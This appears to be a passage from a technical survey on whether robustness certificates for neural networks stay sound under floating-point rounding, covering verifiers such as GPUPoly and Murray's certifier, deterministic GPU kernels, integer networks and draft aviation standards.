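GPUPoly bounds a neuron by back-substitution. It starts with a formula for the neuron in terms of the previous layer, replaces each neuron in that layer with its formula, and continues until only the inputs remain. In the toy network from the beginning, the margin 2·h2 − h1 − 1 becomes 2(a + b) − (a − b) − 1, or a + 3b − 1, when both hidden neurons are active. In a large network, each replacement is a matrix multiplication.

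To allow for rounding, GPUPoly stores each coefficient as an interval. In float32, it calculates the coefficient of a as follows:

1. The products are 2 × 1 = 2 and −1 × 1 = −1.
2. It widens each product to the neighbouring floating-point numbers. The 2 becomes [2 − 2^-23, 2 + 2^-22] and the −1 becomes [−1 − 2^-23, −1 + 2^-24].
3. It adds the lower ends and rounds down, then adds the upper ends and rounds up. The coefficient, which is exactly 1, becomes [1 − 2^-22, 1 + 3 × 2^-23].

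Step 2 allows for rounding in the network's products. The directed rounding in step 3 covers rounding in the verifier's arithmetic. It also covers the network's additions if the network adds in the same order and precision as the verifier.

According to Müller and colleagues, the intervals double the memory and more than double the number of operations. Standard matrix libraries don't work with the intervals, so the researchers wrote their own GPU multiplication routine. GPUPoly was still fast on networks trained to be easy to verify. For a 34-layer network with almost a million neurons, it certified 229 of 356 correctly classified colour photographs at a perturbation of 8/255, with a median time of 34.5 milliseconds. For an 18-layer network without that training, the median time was 397 seconds, even at the much smaller perturbation of 1/500.

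The number format GPUPoly calculates in determines which network its certificate covers, because step 2 moves each product by one step of that format. The ERAN toolkit always passes GPUPoly float64 weights and inputs, so the certificate covers a network that runs in float64 and adds in GPUPoly's order. It does not cover the same network running in float32, where each rounding error can be about 500 million times larger.

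Murray changed ERAN's code to reach GPUPoly's float32 mode and tested it on five image classifiers. The mode did well on MNIST but verified almost nothing on the other four. In this mode the verifier also calculates in float32, and its own outward rounding widens the intervals further, so this result alone doesn't show how much covering the network's rounding contributed to the poor results.

Murray therefore built a more generous version, the comparator. It calculates in float64 but widens each product p by 2^-24 × |p| + 2^-149, which covers the rounding of one float32 product. It makes no allowance for float32 rounding in additions or in the input, so its certificates are not sound for a float32 network. A version that also allowed for these would verify no more images than the comparator.

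The table gives verified accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, with 62 classes in one version and 47 in the other.

| Model | GPUPoly without network rounding | Comparator | GPUPoly's float32 mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
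| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

In float64, covering the network's rounding cost nothing. GPUPoly's standard mode certified exactly the images in the first column.

The float32 losses are large because the widths compound from layer to layer. When GPUPoly replaces a neuron, it multiplies the width of that neuron's coefficient by the absolute values of the weights. Positive and negative weights can cancel in the coefficient but not in its width. A layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs can therefore preserve the length of every vector and still multiply the widths by √128, or about 11.3. In this worst case, every weight is ±1/√128. Eight such layers can multiply the widths by about 2.7 × 10^8, which turns a relative error of 2^-24 into 16.

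Murray's certifier also uses the absolute values of the weights for the new rounding errors in each layer, but it carries existing errors forward using essentially the layer's spectral norm, which is 1 in this example.

The choice of networks favours Murray's certifier, because all five were trained to have a small Lipschitz bound, the quantity it checks. GPUPoly, however, had a smaller region to certify, because Murray replaced each Euclidean ball with a box inside it. Comparing each column of the table with the first avoids both problems and shows severe losses on four models. Murray did not repeat the test on the networks that Müller and colleagues had trained to be easy to verify, where GPUPoly might lose less.

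### One error term on the margin

Murray tested the certifier on the same five image classifiers and on HIGGS, a particle-physics task with 28 input measurements and two classes. All six networks ran in float32. The last column shows the results when the certifier also uses measurements from a float64 run of the network.

| Model | Accuracy | Verified, real-number check | Verified, float32 check | Verified, float32 check with float64 measurements |
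|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.10% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 71.91% | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 83.07% | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 83.59% | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

On five of the six models, accounting for float32 rounding lowers the result by less than four percentage points, and the measurements recover part of that loss. On CIFAR-10 it lowers the result by 19 points. Measuring the rounding error at the certified image raises the CIFAR-10 result from 16.96% to 25.57%, and also measuring the size of each layer's output raises it to 27.52%.

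The rounding allowance has a large effect on CIFAR-10 mainly because the input vectors have large norms and the perturbation ε is small. The rounding allowance grows with the norm of the input, while the real-number check's allowance, L × ε, grows with ε. The largest input norm in the region is 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε for the 62-class EMNIST model, which has the same hidden layers. On average, the rounding allowance was 1.09 times L × ε for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times for EMNIST, so a CIFAR-10 image typically needed about twice the margin that the real-number check requires.

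Murray concludes that the task, not the size of the network, explains the difference between the two averages. They differ by a factor of 14, however, and the input ratio accounts for only a factor of about six. Each neuron in the first CIFAR-10 layer sums 3,072 products, compared with 784 for EMNIST. The longer sum also raises the error bound, which probably explains some of the remaining difference.

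Width has a moderate effect. Murray trained HIGGS networks with hidden layers of 128 to 1,024 neurons. The share of inputs that lost their certificates rose with width from 0.42% to 5.93%, but when measurements were used, it stayed at or below 1.4%.

Murray's certifier is also fast, taking 2 to 8 milliseconds per input on a laptop's CPU, or 5 to 16 with measurements. GPUPoly's standard mode took 104 to 631 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. Murray's certifier must first compute the spectral norms once per network, which took between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes. This step took 19.5 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with tens of hours for the earlier certifier, which used exact fractions.

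Murray then ran the certifier on the false certificates from the earlier attacks. It refused all of them, including those for the 598 ordinary test images whose certificates the search had refuted on the networks with huge biases. On those networks it certified nothing at the standard radii. A buyer would therefore have a clear warning, because the network would come with no certificates despite its 98% accuracy on MNIST.

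Neither Murray's certifier nor the comparator certified any images in float16, because the worst-case error of long float16 sums exceeds any realistic margin. In float64, Murray's certifier lost no certifications.

Murray proved every numbered result in the main theory in Rocq, including the certification check, the overflow conditions, the use of float64 measurements and the calculation of spectral norms. The proofs assume ten standard facts about the spectral norm. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified. Murray wrote it with the help of AI tools and checked that its real-number part exactly reproduces the output of the earlier, verified certifier on three models. That comparison can't test the new floating-point parts, which Murray audited by hand, so a programming mistake there could still produce a false certificate.

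The certificate covers a fully connected ReLU network that runs in float32, rounds each operation to nearest, keeps subnormals and uses the weights in the file. The runtime may add each neuron's products in any order, but it must add the bias last. With larger constants, the certificate also covers runtimes that flush subnormals to zero, though Murray's program doesn't implement those constants.

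### The network as a C program

A software verifier treats the network as a C program whose variables have finite formats, so it needs no separate error term. It checks whether any input can make an assertion fail. For SoftSign, the assertion is that a larger input never gives a smaller output, and the verifier can find the float32 counterexample near x = 15.

Manino and colleagues built the benchmark NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to measure how well verifiers account for floating-point execution. Its 912 programs range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers knew the correct verdict for each program in advance. They constructed some programs to be safe or unsafe, and checked others by testing every input, which is feasible for a function of one float32 number because there are only about four billion inputs.

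On average, the eight verifiers gave correct verdicts 11% of the time and wrong ones 3% of the time, so about one definite answer in five was wrong. This is a serious weakness in a verifier, and precise arithmetic alone doesn't prevent it. Manino and colleagues conclude that the tools cannot reliably check more than one layer at a time. They also cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove two matrix-multiplication algorithms equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10. The largest network in the benchmark is smaller than Murray's smallest, which has 216,000 parameters.

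The tools may improve. Most got much better between 2023 and 2024, after the first version of the benchmark appeared. The annual software verification competition has included the second version since its 2026 edition, but that version has had a more moderate effect so far.

The C source fixes the number formats and the order of operations, but the compiler and the mathematical library can still change the result. For example, a compiler that uses a fused multiply-add changes every prediction of the earlier network that computes a × a − c. A software verifier that follows the source would prove that the network always predicts class B, which is true of the source but false of the compiled program.

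Functions such as tanh raise a similar problem, because the C standard leaves their exact results to the library. Manino and colleagues supplied the verifiers with the source code of two libraries:

- **MUSL** guarantees a correctly rounded square root but allows small errors in other functions.
- **CORE-MATH** rounds its functions correctly and uses formally verified algorithms. It has no square root, and its float32 sine and cosine use 128-bit arithmetic, which most of the verifiers don't support.

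Adding this code changed the results little, but it makes the claim more precise, since a proof that uses MUSL's tanh applies only to programs that use the same tanh.

The certificate therefore covers one C program, compiled so that every operation keeps the format, order and rounding in the source, and linked to the library that the verifier assumed. That could suit a small controller whose developers fix the compiler settings, but the certificate doesn't cover a PyTorch model whose kernels come from a closed GPU library.

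### Mixed-integer and constraint solvers

FMIPVerify (2024) combines mixed-integer linear programming with intervals that cover the rounded results. Murray counts it among the few verifiers whose certificates are sound for a network executed in floating point. Its developers evaluated it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, using networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. These tests don't show whether the method works at the scale of GPUPoly or Murray's certifier.

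Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, propose a solver called JET that runs on GPUs. It searches for a counterexample in four steps:

1. It gives every neuron an interval and narrows the intervals by working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the condition that the property fails. It rounds every interval outward.
2. If an interval becomes empty, no counterexample exists in that part of the input region, and JET discards it.
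3. Otherwise, it tests the midpoint of the region. If the midpoint violates the property, JET reports it.
4. If not, it halves the widest input interval and repeats the process on both halves. It gives up on pieces narrower than 10^-6 and then answers "unknown" unless it finds a counterexample elsewhere.

JET uses outward rounding to account for rounding errors in its own arithmetic, but its equations describe the network over the real numbers. Its proofs are therefore sound for the real-number model but don't cover any floating-point runtime.

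Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine instances from a competition benchmark called SAT ReLU, allowing five minutes for each. Every network in the benchmark encodes a logical formula whose satisfiability is known. A counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1, because with any other value, an output that must not be positive becomes positive. A tiny rounding error in the wrong direction can therefore hide every counterexample.

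α,β-CROWN wrongly reported two of the unsafe instances as safe when it ran on a CPU, and one of them again on a GPU. PyRAT made the same two mistakes on a GPU, where it doesn't control rounding. In its sound CPU mode PyRAT made no mistakes but finished only one instance, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to the time lost in switching rounding modes. JET also made no mistakes, but it solved only two instances. Both answers were counterexamples, so JET did not prove any network safe.

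The wrong answers appeared after Tsao and Talbot switched off the attacks that these tools normally run first. With the attacks on, α,β-CROWN had made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 competition. The experiment doesn't separate rounding errors from ordinary programming mistakes, but it suggests that a tool's lack of errors can depend on its attacks finding counterexamples that its proof method would miss.

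Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) address a different gap in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*. They seek a guarantee that a network keeps its original classifications after quantisation, which stores its numbers in a coarser format and can change its predictions. According to Murray, work of this kind bounds the difference between two versions of a network over a region of inputs but assumes that both run in real arithmetic. Despite the paper's title, such a guarantee covers the change made by quantisation but not rounding while the original floating-point network runs. Networks that use only integers avoid some of this rounding.

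### How the competition judges borderline counterexamples

When one tool reports a counterexample and another certifies the same instance, the annual verification competition places the burden of proof on the tool that reported the counterexample. Earlier competitions also accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only to within a fixed tolerance.

Ladner and colleagues changed this rule for 2026 because a property that holds as written can fail when its constraints are relaxed. One tool could then prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and the judges would have to accept both results.

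Under the new rules, the input must lie exactly within the permitted region. The organisers run it in ONNX Runtime and compare the outputs with the constraints. Suppose a counterexample requires a margin of zero or less:

| Margin in the organisers' run | Verdict on the counterexample | Points for the tool that found it | Effect on a rival's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10^-7 | correct | 10 | counts as wrong and loses 150 points |
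| 10^-5 | correct within tolerance | 10 | none |
| 10^-3 | incorrect | −150 | none |

The middle row applies to outputs that miss the constraints by at most 10^-4. The organisers no longer treat such a counterexample as proof against the rival answer, and two contradictory answers can both earn full points. This is a sensible way to score tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from ONNX Runtime's, but a full score doesn't establish which answer is true of any particular deployment.

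The organisers fixed the versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python in the reference environment, but not the processor. They ran each counterexample on the CPU of whichever of three types of cloud machine the tool's team had chosen. If the processors differ, the same input could in principle fall into different rows of the table.

The competition's error counts are also a poor guide to soundness under rounding, because they include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false certificates. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each. The new tool Agate had 955, which its developer attributes to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

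Two benchmarks test certificates more directly. SAT ReLU has known answers, and SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. The organisers eventually want tools to supply each certificate with a proof that a separate program could check. Checking these proofs would expose mistakes in the verifier, but a proof about the real-number network would still not account for rounding in the deployed network.

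## Trials of runtimes made to match the verified arithmetic

Developers can also change the runtime instead of the verifier, so that the deployed network uses the arithmetic that the proof assumes. Most of this work comes from people who want reproducible results rather than certificates, and most kinds of reproducibility don't make a certificate true.

### Four kinds of agreement

| Agreement | What stays the same | What a certificate gains |
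|---|---|---|
| Repeatable on one machine | The bits from run to run, with the same software and settings | Someone can replay a counterexample |
| Across batch sizes | The bits for one input, whatever else is in the batch | The scores depend only on the input |
| Across machines | The bits on every supported machine | A proof about one machine applies to the others |
| With a written semantics | The match between the outputs and a published rule | The proof's assumption about the arithmetic is true |

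A runtime that always computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in float32 returns 0 on every run, in every batch and on every machine, yet a certificate that relies on the exact answer, 1, is false. The cuBLAS bug that drops the last terms of some dot products is also repeatable, but only for a given matrix shape, GPU model and library version.

Weaker kinds of agreement still help. A server that returns the same bits at every batch size computes a single function of one image, which is what the VNN-LIB language requires. If several machines agree with each other, a proof that holds for one holds for the others, but someone first has to show that one of them follows the semantics used in the proof.

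A written semantics can leave some bits of the result undetermined. Murray's float32 certifier allows any order of the products. A runtime that met its other conditions could therefore change that order from batch to batch, and the certificates would still hold.

### Library modes and their conditions

Existing libraries promise repeatability under conditions that the user must maintain. Yang and colleagues summarise three of these promises:

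- **oneMKL**, Intel's mathematical library for CPUs, returns the same bits from run to run only if the executable, the number of threads and the choice of vector instructions all stay the same. Intel warns that fixing the instructions can more than halve the speed.
- **PyTorch** has a deterministic mode that substitutes deterministic operators and stops with an error if none exists. The guarantee covers one release on one platform.
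- **cuBLAS** promises the same bits only on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of processors, and not across versions of NVIDIA's toolkit.

None of these promises includes an order of addition, so a verifier can't use them to narrow its bounds.

Making results repeatable can take little extra time. For *TAO*, a protocol for checking computations that someone else has run, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) switched on the deterministic settings in PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries and switched off TF32 and fast-math. This slowed the language model Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%, though different GPUs still gave slightly different outputs. For a verifier, switching off TF32 and fast-math is more useful than the deterministic settings, because a float32 error model doesn't cover either of them.

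### Kernels with a fixed order of additions

The batch size on a language-model server changes constantly. Willison (2025) quotes a report by Thinking Machines Lab, which found that this is the main reason the same prompt gets different answers. The problem affects CPUs and Google's TPU accelerators as well as GPUs. The company wrote replacement kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention whose results don't depend on batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, built on these kernels. According to Yang and colleagues, the fixed order of operations reduced matrix-multiplication throughput by about 20% compared with cuBLAS.

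DeepSeek went further with its model DeepSeek-V4, making the whole training stack deterministic and independent of batch size. Yang and colleagues list the main changes:

1. DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library and dropped split-K wherever a kernel could do without it.
2. When computing gradients, each GPU processor adds into its own buffer. A later step adds the buffers in a fixed order, which replaces atomic additions.
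3. The compiler leaves fast-math off by default and matches NVIDIA's reference compiler, so that no transformation changes a bit.

DeepSeek reports that its matrix multiplication matches or beats standard split-K in most major cases, so the 20% is not a necessary price.

Yang and colleagues' own measurements agree. For large matrix products, their bit-exact copy of cuBLAS ran at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed, compared with 61% to 88% for kernels from PyTorch's compiler that could do the arithmetic in any order. When they merged each product with the operation that follows it, the merged version reached 95% to 168% of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate kernel, because the GPU had to launch only one kernel.

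Copying cuBLAS bit for bit requires knowing which order of operations it uses for each matrix shape. The researchers sent 8.25 million queries to the library's cost model to find every result it can return for one family of kernels, then worked out the arithmetic behind each result. The resulting tables document the semantics of a closed library, but each table applies to only one GPU architecture and one generation of cuBLAS.

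A simpler rule for the order of addition would be easier to verify. Yang and colleagues added an option to the Triton compiler that makes kernels sum neighbouring terms in pairs, then sum those results in pairs, and so on. This forms a balanced tree whose shape depends only on the number of terms. In 19 of 27 tests, these kernels ran within 10% of the speed of kernels with no fixed order.

The balanced tree would also tighten a verifier's error bound. The first layer of Murray's CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products per neuron. Adding them in a balanced tree instead of an unknown order reduces the maximum number of additions a product can pass through from 3,071 to 12. The constant in the dot-product bound falls by a factor of about 236, from γ₃₀₇₂ to γ₁₃. Since the rounding allowance is nearly proportional to this constant, balanced trees in every layer would probably restore most of the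 19 percentage points that Murray's certifier lost on CIFAR-10, though nobody has tried this. The Triton option applies to ordinary sums but not to products on matrix units, so a developer using it would lose the matrix units' speed.

With exact accumulation, the order of the additions does not affect the result. Yang and colleagues cite designs in which a 4,288-bit accumulator holds any float64 dot product without error and rounds it once at the end. This gives the simplest possible semantics, the exact dot product correctly rounded, but takes several times as much work.

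### Comparing compiled kernels without running them

Someone who has chosen a fixed order still needs to know whether the compiled kernel uses it. Yang and colleagues built a program that reads two compiled GPU kernels and decides whether they always return identical bits. For NVIDIA GPUs it reads PTX, a text form of the compiled code, as follows:

1. It follows one thread through the code without giving the thread a number, and records the expression that each register holds.
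2. For every output, this produces a tree of operations whose leaves are the memory addresses of the inputs.
3. It puts the two operands of each addition or multiplication into a standard order, because swapping them doesn't change the result. It leaves the grouping of additions alone.
4. It condenses each tree into a short signature. If the signatures of two kernels match, it declares them equivalent.

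When the checker can't interpret an instruction, it compares the instruction's text. It can therefore mistake equivalent kernels for different ones, but it shouldn't make the opposite mistake.

The researchers tested the checker on 51,152 configurations of 47 kernels on one NVIDIA GPU. Every pair that it declared equivalent returned the same bytes on every test input. It often failed to recognise pairs that were equivalent, as the number of groups into which it sorted the configurations shows:

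| Kernel | Configurations | Groups found by the checker | Groups with identical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 6,304 | 1 | 1 |
| Softmax | 144 | 8 | 4 |
| Layer normalisation | 144 | 19 | 9 |
| FlashAttention | 2,720 | 2,655 | 266 |

The checker was exact for matrix multiplication, but it found ten times too many groups for attention. An autotuner restricted to one of those attention groups would miss many fast configurations that return the same bits.

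The checker compares kernels with each other, so it doesn't establish what either one computes. A developer could connect it to a proof by writing a plain reference kernel with a known order of operations, verifying the network for that order, and letting the autotuner choose only kernels equivalent to the reference. The autotuner already accepts a reference kernel from the user. If the kernels use matrix units, the proof also needs a model of the rounding inside each instruction, because the checker assumes only that the instructions behave the same way in both kernels.

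The checker reads PTX assembly but not the machine code that runs on the GPU. NVIDIA's assembler, or the driver when a program loads, translates the PTX into that code, whose format the company doesn't document. The assembler may regroup additions that it classifies as safe to regroup. Yang and colleagues therefore claim soundness only for the PTX.

They also suggest that their descriptor of a matrix product could guarantee bit-identical results across machines, but they did not test this. Khattak and Mikaitis's models of the matrix units suggest that the guarantee would fail between some generations, such as the A100 and the H100, unless the descriptor also specified the unit's internal rounding.

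### Proofs about the compiler

On ordinary processors, a verified compiler can remove much of this uncertainty. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. According to Yang and colleagues, the proof covers floating-point arithmetic. In the earlier network that computes a × a − c, CompCert would have to keep the source code's two roundings, whereas another compiler might use a fused multiply-add instead.

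This meets the condition that software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC leave unchecked. They prove a property of the C source, and CompCert carries it over to the machine code. Together they can cover a small controller whose C code includes its mathematical functions. The main limitation is that the software verifiers can't yet reliably check more than one layer at a time. Murray's certifier scales better, and a plain C loop that adds the bias last would meet its assumptions.

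Translation validation checks a single compilation instead of the whole compiler. A solver tries to prove that the compiled program does only what the original program allows. Alive2 does this for LLVM, the system Clang is built on, and MLIR-TV does it for a format that many deep-learning compilers use. MLIR-TV replaces floating-point arithmetic and sums with looser approximations to finish in reasonable time. Yang and colleagues note that none of these tools determines whether two GPU kernels return identical bits.

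Verified source code addresses an earlier step, from the network to the C program. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* uses the proof tool Why3 to write operators such as addition and sigmoid twice, first as a mathematical definition and then as an implementation on C-compatible arrays that is proved to satisfy the definition. Why3 turns the implementation into C code, which the developers compile with GCC to check its syntax. A deployed program compiled with GCC would still depend on how GCC handles floating point, so CompCert would be a natural choice of compiler.

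*TorchLean* (2026) defines networks in the proof language Lean and uses one definition of each network for specification, execution and verification. The guarantee is incomplete because its fast kernels remain outside the proof. The developers label these kernels as interfaces to unverified code, so users can see exactly which parts they must trust without proof.

### Networks that calculate in integers

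Integer arithmetic removes the problem of order at its source. Suppose a network stores each weight as s_w × q and each activation as s_z × p, where q and p are 8-bit integers from −128 to 127 and the scales s_w and s_z are fixed. A neuron's weighted sum is then

Σ (s_w q)(s_z p) = s_w s_z × Σ qp

The processor computes Σ qp in 32-bit integers. No product is larger than 128 × 128 = 2^14, so a sum of up to 131,071 products can't overflow. For the 3,072 products in the CIFAR-10 layer, the sum is at most about 50 million, far below the limit of about 2.1 billion. Without overflow every addition is exact, so the result doesn't depend on split-K, atomic additions, thread layout or batch size. GPUs also have matrix units that compute such products exactly. The Ozaki scheme, which Yang and colleagues describe, uses these units to multiply floating-point matrices by splitting the numbers into 8-bit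 pieces.

If a sum can overflow, the semantics must state what happens. Some hardware saturates, replacing any signed 8-bit result above 127 with 127. On such hardware, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 when evaluated from left to right, but 100 when the subtraction is done first. Hardware that wraps around turns the intermediate sum of 200 into −56 but gives 100 in either order.

The runtime rounds again between layers because the next layer needs 8-bit inputs. It multiplies the sum by M = s_w s_z / s_out, where s_out is the scale of the new activations, and rounds the result to an integer. If the sum is 5 and M is 0.5, the exact result is 2.5, which becomes 2 if ties round to the even neighbour and 3 if they round away from zero. The runtime may also store M in float32, or replace the multiplication by M with an integer multiplication and a shift, and the two methods can give results on different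 sides of a tie.

One step in an 8-bit activation is about 0.4% of its range, which is far larger than a float32 rounding error. Disagreements are rarer than in floating point because they occur only near a tie, but a perturbation region may well contain an input that causes one. A verifier therefore needs the following:

| Step | Independent of order? | What the semantics must state |
|---|---|---|
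| Converting the input to integers | No sum involved | Scale, rounding rule and limits |
| Multiplying and adding | Yes, if nothing overflows | Width of the accumulator and what overflow does |
| Rescaling between layers | No sum involved | How the runtime stores M, and how it rounds |
| ReLU and clamping to 8 bits | No sum involved | Limits |
| Sigmoid or softmax | Depends on the method | The table or formula that the runtime uses |

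With these rules fixed, a verifier can reason about the integer network exactly. It must work from the same integers that the device uses, because a certificate for the original float32 network does not cover the coarser integer network.

### Accepting outputs within a tolerance

TAO doesn't require results to be bit-for-bit identical. It is designed for users who pay an untrusted provider to run a publicly available model. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the result, and anyone may rerun the model and challenge the result. If someone does, the two sides repeatedly divide the network until they find the single operator on which they disagree.

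Yao and colleagues use two kinds of tolerance for this last operator. One is a theoretical rounding bound, either worst-case or a narrower probabilistic one. To set the other, measured tolerance, they ran each model on 50 inputs and several types of GPU, recorded the largest differences for each operator, and multiplied them by a safety factor of three. For transformers, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

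They then attacked the protocol by adding small errors after the operators, always within the tolerance, to change the model's prediction. Success depended on how close the target class was to the original one:

| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 14.6% to 58.6% | 0% | 6.4% to 12.6% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Measured differences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

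The high rates for the worst-case bound show that an output can pass a sound check at every operator and still have the wrong label. They aren't evidence that results from honest GPUs often differ, because the attacker in this experiment chooses every error freely, while a real runtime's errors partly cancel.

A tolerance can still support a robustness certificate. Suppose a runtime check accepts an output only if each score is within τ of its value in a reference execution. The winning score may be τ too low and a rival's score τ too high, so the margin can shrink by up to 2τ. If a verifier has proved that the reference margin exceeds 2τ throughout the region, every accepted output has the certified label. In the toy network, the verifier's lower bound on the margin is 0.2 at ε = 0.1, so any τ below 0.1 is small enough.

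This argument works even if τ comes from measurements, because the check enforces τ for each input. If τ is too small, the runtime rejects some correctly computed outputs, but no certificate becomes false.

TAO as built doesn't meet these conditions. Its tolerances apply to single operators, and Yao and colleagues deliberately don't combine them into a bound on the final scores. A result also stands if nobody challenges it, and their example of an adequate supervision rate is about 5%. The reference is another GPU run, so a verifier would need a separate rounding bound for that run.

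Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a tolerated difference can change which class scores highest, and suggest agreeing in advance on a rule for choosing among nearly equal scores. Such a rule could pick a class other than the certified one, so the verifier would have to prove that the certified class leads by too large a margin for the rule to apply.

### Draft rules for aircraft and for ONNX

Aviation engineers must show that a network on an aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained and tested. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards organisation, and SAE International are drafting a joint standard for this, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It requires an unambiguous description of the model between training and implementation, and the implementation must preserve the meaning of that description.

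*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, defines four levels of detail for that description. They correspond roughly to the assumptions of different verifiers:

| Level | What the description specifies | Proofs that need about this much |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Functions on real numbers | α,β-CROWN, Marabou |
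| SL1 | Number formats and results outside their range | Murray's certifier, with added rules for rounding and the bias |
| SL2 | Order of every operation, and formulas for functions such as tanh | CBMC, ESBMC |
| SL3 | Use of registers and fused multiply-adds, and the rounding mode | Proofs about exact bits |

The engineers consider bit-for-bit agreement too costly and use a tolerance instead. One of their models estimates a helicopter's weight. Its R² score, a measure of fit, was 0.841 and had to stay above 0.83, from which they calculated that no output may change by more than 0.008. They then compared implementations with the trained model on 4,288 test samples:

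| Implementation | Largest change in output | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| float32, C code on an embedded processor | 7 × 10^-7 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 4 × 10^-4 | Yes |
| float16 | 3 × 10^-3 | Yes |
| bfloat16 | 2 × 10^-2 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 2 × 10^-2 | No |

This is good evidence that the accuracy measured on the test set is preserved. But a robustness certificate requires the limit to hold for every input in a region, and the engineers leave a sound proof of that to future work. Their other model, which estimates loads on the aircraft, is a fully connected ReLU network, so Murray's deviation bound could probably provide such a proof for it.

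The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a target date of June 2026. The drafting committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft due on December 31, 2026, with supporting documents to follow in June 2027. The first issue covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and finish learning before deployment. It excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, is preparing binding rules separately. It published a first proposal in November 2025 and was still preparing its responses to public comments in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

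ONNX is a natural format for the required description, but it doesn't fully reach even SL1. The SONNX working group is preparing formal semantics for part of ONNX and aims to define a safety-related profile. Jenn's 2026 conference talk, *SONNX*, presented only initial results. ONNX's *Working Groups* explains that such groups submit their specifications to the project's permanent interest groups for approval, so a finished SONNX document would not automatically become part of the standard.

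Users are also divided about SONNX. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) calls it promising but objects that it introduces a format few machine-learning developers use. Jenn says the group intends to stay within the ONNX standard. The helicopter engineers kept ordinary ONNX files and rebuilt the algorithm by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software. They point out that SONNX will be useful only once certified projects can get approved tools to import its models and generate code from them.
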